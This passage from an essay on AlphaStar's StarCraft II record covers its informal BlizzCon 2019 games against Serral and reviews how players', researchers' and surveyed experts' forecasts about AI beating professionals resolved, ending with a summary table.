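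The test only partly addressed the complaint that AlphaStar was an unfamiliar opponent. Ladder players often face strangers, so neither side could prepare for the other, which was fairer than the December matches. But players who didn't know they were facing a program couldn't look for its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their test did not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. Churchill also told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

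### BlizzCon, November 2019

Visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, could play AlphaStar on 1 and 2 November (Mamiit, 2019, *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*). At the opening ceremony, Blizzard's president, J. Allen Brack, warned them, "You will not win," according to mxdwn (2019).

Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, was one of the people who played AlphaStar there. The details come from spectators, who recorded a 4–1 win for AlphaStar. It won three games as Protoss, two of them apparently without much trouble, and one as Zerg with an early attack that barely succeeded. It lost as Terran, after it kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack long after Serral had switched to stronger units.

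This is the most impressive score in AlphaStar's record, but the games were informal. Serral had no warm-up and did not use his own equipment, which matters in a game that depends heavily on practised hand movements. Even if the two players were equal, a given side would score at least this well about one time in five.

The score is still much better than you would expect from the ladder ratings. Against a player rated 7,000, even the Protoss agent would have less than a one in a thousand chance of winning at least four games out of five. Spectators believed that the convention version was newer than the one on the ladder, and it may have been considerably stronger. The conditions may also have handicapped Serral badly.

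Another player's results suggest that AlphaStar was weaker in repeated play. He won seven of his ten games against it at the same event, also without a warm-up or his own equipment, and one spectator thought he had largely worked out how to beat it by the end. A long series against a champion with time to prepare would have been a much better test. But DeepMind already considered the StarCraft II challenge complete, and Silver had said that the lab "may rest at this point".

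## Forecasts before and after the match, and how they resolved

### What the players expected

People were predicting the outcome of a StarCraft match almost three years before AlphaStar played one. In March 2016, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a five-game match. On the day of the first game, Google's Jeff Dean said DeepMind was considering StarCraft as one of its next goals (Yoon, 2016, *Blizzard CEO wants to see AI-human Starcraft match*).

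Lim "BoxeR" Yo-hwan, a professional since 2001 and one of the most famous StarCraft players, told the Yonhap news agency that it would be "a mistake to think artificial intelligence could beat humans in StarCraft". According to Kotaku Australia, he thought situational strategy mattered far more in StarCraft than in Go, which made StarCraft "an area where AI cannot catch up". A few days earlier, Lee "Flash" Young-ho, who had recently retired, had suggested that StarCraft might be too hard for AlphaGo.

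MaNa's 5–0 defeat was enough to refute BoxeR's forecast that AI would never beat a professional. He could object that AlphaStar was too fast, or that it never played the original 1998 game, in which he had made his name. But he had also said that AI could not reach professional level, and the ladder version reached the lower end of that level under tighter limits.

AlphaStar showed the weakness BoxeR expected when it lost to MaNa and Serral, failing both times to adapt to what its opponent was doing. But he wrongly assumed that a program with this weakness could not beat a professional.

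In 2017 MIT Technology Review interviewed two more South Korean players. Byun Hyun Woo, the 2016 StarCraft II world champion, then 24, did not think AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He thought programs like AlphaGo reacted poorly to unexpected situations and that it was hard to build one system that made both good short-term and good long-term decisions. Lee Jaedong, a recently retired professional, was less confident that professionals would keep winning, because programs never tire and can act much faster than people.

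Lee wanted a cap on the program's speed. Byun opposed any restriction because he thought it would spoil a contest between the best human and the best machine. His forecast, which proved wrong within about two years, is unusually easy to judge because he had accepted the advantages AlphaStar got from its speed and raw interface. Lee gave no date, but he named the advantage that Korzekwa later thought had probably decided the December games.

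### What forecasters could see

The players had good reason to be confident, because the programs they could watch played poorly. At the end of October 2017, Song Byung-gu, a former world champion, played four bots at Sejong University in Seoul. *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft—for Now* (Kim and Lee, 2017) described the event as the first contest between AI systems and professionals. Song won 4–0 in less than half an hour. The university's own MJ bot lasted about ten minutes (Lee, *AI still has long way to go*), and the other three, including Facebook's CherryPi, lost in under six minutes each.

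StarCraft programs could already issue tens of thousands of commands a minute, as MIT Technology Review had noted, but speed alone was not enough. Song found that these four played in stereotyped ways and made poor decisions in combat. MJ bot followed a script and could not learn.

In March 2016, StarCraft AI developer Kim Kyung-joong thought a win over the best humans was still several years away. *Starcraft AI needs several more years work to beat best humans* (Tyson, 2016) reported his explanation that, however well a program controlled its units, it lost whenever a human answered with a stronger combination of units or used a transport to land troops in its main base. AlphaStar overcame MaNa's stronger units in December 2018, but lost to his use of a transport in January 2019.

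Song blamed the bots' weakness on how few people were working on them. He said that humans might lose in less than three to four years if companies such as Google and Facebook invested more, and MaNa lost to AlphaStar less than 14 months later.

David Churchill, who had advised DeepMind on its StarCraft tools, was more cautious. He told MIT Technology Review that a program might beat a professional like Byun or Lee in five to ten years. In WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017), he guessed that a bot would take five years to beat a human. Both times he added that Go experts had made similar estimates just before AlphaGo appeared. AlphaStar beat MaNa within two years, so his caveat proved better than his estimate. In Churchill's defence, MaNa had never been world champion, unlike Byun. But even AlphaStar's informal 4–1 win over Serral came in 2019, well before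 Churchill's earliest date.

Yoon reported that in April 2016 Blizzard's chief executive, Michael Morhaime, said professional strategy would be hard for programs to imitate, but that they might surpass humans once they had improved enough. He gave no date, and no result could have proved him wrong. For a match, he wanted a limit on how fast the computer could enter orders, and he said the choice of human opponent would be important. Critics of the December games later raised both points.

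In early 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, put a 50% chance on an AI system beating a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, though he admitted that he did not know the best way to judge such a match. Brundage (2018) mentioned in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that he had since turned the forecast into a bet. AlphaStar beat MaNa 12 days before the deadline, so the forecast came true. However, DeepMind announced the win 24 days after the deadline, so a bet that counted only results made public by 31 December would have resolved as false.

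Brundage had also given a 60% chance that a bot using deep learning, the neural-network method behind AlphaStar, would finish in the top three of the 2017 StarCraft AI competition. The best such bot came fourth. That result gave little reason to expect a neural network to beat a strong professional the following year.

In 2016 Alex Irpan guessed that DeepMind would need five to ten years to beat a professional, but it took less than three. He was too pessimistic because, as he later wrote, he had not expected imitation learning to work at all in such a long game. A program that copies humans makes small errors, which lead it into positions that humans rarely reach. It has few examples to copy there, so its next errors are larger. If its average error per decision is ε, the total error over T decisions can grow in proportion to T²ε. A game with ten times as many decisions could therefore produce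 a hundred times as much total error. A game of Go has at most about 250 moves, while a game of StarCraft has thousands of decision points.

But this is a worst case, and AlphaStar reached about Gold level by imitation alone. Irpan suspected that Blizzard's huge collection of games, from players of many skill levels, contained enough mistakes for the network to learn to recover from them.

### DeepMind's own caution

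DeepMind's public statements gave forecasters little help. At BlizzCon in 2016, its speaker said there was "still a long way to go", but that an agent might one day play the BlizzCon champion in a show match (Blizzplanet, 2016). In March 2018, Oriol Vinyals described agents that moved the camera away from their base and failed to bring it back. When they found the base again by luck, they might select all their workers and send them away. When Groot asked him in *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* whether the program would eventually surpass every human, Vinyals said he could not predict whether it would beat the very best.

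By November 2018 the agents were winning half their games against the built-in opponent on "Insane" difficulty, according to PC Gamer's *Blizzard will show off Google's Deepmind AI in StarCraft 2*. This was clear progress but far from evidence that they could beat a professional, and Vinyals still described the research as early.

DeepMind also took care to hide the matches. Irpan recounts MaNa saying that staff had made him and TLO cover their Team Liquid clothes with DeepMind hoodies so that nobody would guess why they were there. In January 2019 the public could still forecast contests between much weaker programs. Metaculus' *Will the SAIDA Starcraft bot win the Student Starcraft AI Tournament?* (2019) drew 33 forecasters, who put the chance at 50%. It closed four days before DeepMind's announcement.

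### The 2016 expert survey

Researchers often judge whether AI milestones arrive early or late by comparing them with the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Grace and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Each person who answered the questions about specific tasks saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, and only 24 people gave estimates for StarCraft.

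AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full task as "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", with the condition "given a video of the screen". The description in Grace and colleagues' paper breaks off after "at least 50", so readers of the paper alone would not know about the video.

The survey also asked when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not the lab chose to try.

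Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a given chance of being achieved. Their median answers were two years for a 10% chance, five for 50% and ten for 90%. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their medians were 70% within ten years, 90% within 20 and 99% within 50. The ten-year estimate was thus 90% with the first wording and 70% with the second. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which put the 50% date six years away, in mid-2022.

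*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers and estimated a 25% chance of professional-level StarCraft AI by mid-2020, 50% by early 2023 and 75% by early 2027.

AlphaStar's January 2019 results did not meet the survey's condition, because TLO and MaNa were not the best players in the world and AlphaStar received lists of units instead of video. The ladder version also received lists, so its win over Serral did not meet the condition either. We cannot tell from the survey whether AlphaStar arrived earlier than experts expected, because they were predicting a harder task.

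Later researchers treated the milestone as unresolved. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives no StarCraft estimate from its own 2019 survey, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept the 2016 wording and put "given only video of screen" in the task's short label.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to score the 2016 forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). Shortly after publication, its author changed the StarCraft milestone from achieved to not achieved by February 2023. He used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). By his method, the experts had given the milestone a 50% chance of being achieved by then, so the change left their score on this item at 0.5², or 0.25.

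Even "not achieved" is too firm a verdict for this question. The author counted only public achievements, which he acknowledged was conservative. A lab might have been able to build such an agent but not tried, especially as DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete in 2019. Korzekwa gathered from people with more machine learning expertise that playing from the screen was not out of reach.

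### Predictions made after the match

Korzekwa ran an informal survey in early 2019, mostly among Facebook friends, colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism group. He got 20 usable answers. Eight people said they had expected AlphaStar's level of play at around that time, seven had expected it later, one had expected it earlier, and four had no expectation. The respondents already knew the result, so their answers are weak evidence of what they had expected beforehand.

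He also asked when the public would see an agent that played from screen pixels at human speed and was clearly better than the best humans. The median answer was two years, or early 2021. Any agent that met these conditions would also have achieved the 2016 milestone, so if Rethink Priorities was right that the milestone had not been achieved by February 2023, the median forecast was too early. Korzekwa warned against inferring much from his forecasting questions because he thought he had worded them too loosely.

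Irpan's predictions of February 2019 were more precise. If DeepMind removed the global view of the map but added no other restrictions, he expected AlphaStar to be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series within a year, with any pairing of races and on any maps. If DeepMind also limited how fast AlphaStar could act in short bursts, he still put the chance above 50%. He concluded that going from good to excellent was easier than becoming good, because the first win over a professional took almost three years of research, while the improvement needed to beat MaNa took another week of training.

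DeepMind added speed limits, so the first prediction never applied. For the second, Irpan had suggested a limit of about 700 APM, but DeepMind's ladder limit came to 264 actions a minute by its own way of counting. Irpan accepted this as a fair test when he reviewed his forecasts in November, though it was arguably too strict for his prediction to apply. By then he had lowered his estimate from about 55% to 45%. The ladder ratings point to a clear failure. The best evidence against that is the informal win over Serral, but it covers only one opponent.

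Irpan also wrongly predicted that DeepMind would keep changing agents between games. DeepMind stopped doing so for the ladder test, but his November review did not mention this mistake.

Irpan's worst forecast came in July 2019, when Blizzard announced the ladder test and he expected AlphaStar to beat everyone. He later called this "rather decidedly wrong". He had assumed that DeepMind announced things only when it was sure of success, but the company may have had to tell players about the test for legal reasons. Before the January match, by contrast, DeepMind's secrecy had hidden how strong AlphaStar was.

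### Which forecasts came true

Any score for these forecasts depends on what counts as professional or superhuman play. Korzekwa's (2020) history of StarCraft programs for AI Impacts dates the progress from beginner to "superhuman" play to 1998–2018. But the text on the same page puts AlphaStar only at "a broadly high professional level" and does not claim it was stronger than MaNa. An earlier version, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), described the same period as progress from beginner to "high professional human level".

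A more modest label than "superhuman" fits the evidence better. Researchers still disagreed about the word after the ladder test. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to become "essentially" superhuman so quickly, while Churchill said in the same article that AlphaStar was not even close to world-champion level. Dozens of players could still beat AlphaStar in late 2019, so "superhuman" describes at most its unit control in 2018. Using the 2018 date to measure how quickly AI overtakes the best humans makes the process look faster than it was.

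The table lists the forecasts in order. "January 2019" means the eleven games that DeepMind had made public by the end of that month.

| Forecaster and date | Stated condition | Deadline | Met by January 2019? | Met later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxeR, March 2016 | AI cannot beat humans at StarCraft | None | Refuted, if StarCraft II counts | Refuted again on the ladder |
| Flash, March 2016 | StarCraft may be too hard for AlphaGo | None | Unresolvable | Unresolvable |
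| Kim Kyung-joong, March 2016 | AI needs several years to beat the best humans | Vague | Unresolvable | Unresolvable |
| Morhaime, April 2016 | AI may surpass humans once it improves enough | None | Unresolvable | Unresolvable |
| Irpan, 2016 | DeepMind beats a professional in five to ten years | 2021–2026 | Yes, earlier than he expected | Already met |
| Expert survey, mid-2016 | Feasible to beat the best players half the time from video | 50% chance by 2021 or 2022, depending on the method | No | Not publicly by February 2023 |
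| Brundage, early 2017 | 50% chance that AI beats a professional | End of 2018 | Yes, in December, but announced after the deadline | Already met |
| Byun, 2017 | AI will not beat a professional in his lifetime | His lifetime | Refuted | Already refuted |
| Lee Jaedong, 2017 | Machines will win if they keep improving | None | Unresolvable | Unresolvable |
| Churchill, 2017 | AI beats a human in five years, or a top professional in five to ten | 2022, or 2022–2027 | Yes for a professional, earlier than he expected | Serral's informal loss in 2019, for a champion |
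| Song, October 2017 | Humans may lose if companies invest more | Late 2020 to late 2021 | Yes, if StarCraft II counts | Already met |
| Vinyals, March 2018 | Declined to predict a win over the very best | None | Unresolvable | Unresolvable |
| Korzekwa's respondents, early 2019 | Clearly better than the best humans, from pixels and at human speed | Early 2021 (median) | No | No, if the 2023 scoring is right |
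| Irpan, February 2019 | Beats any professional, with no new speed limits | February 2020 | No | Void, because DeepMind added limits |
| Irpan, February 2019 | Over 50% chance of the same with speed limits | February 2020 | No | Probably not, on the ladder ratings |
| Irpan, July 2019 | Beats everyone in blind ladder games | The 2019 test | Made afterwards | No, it lost 29 of its final 90 games |
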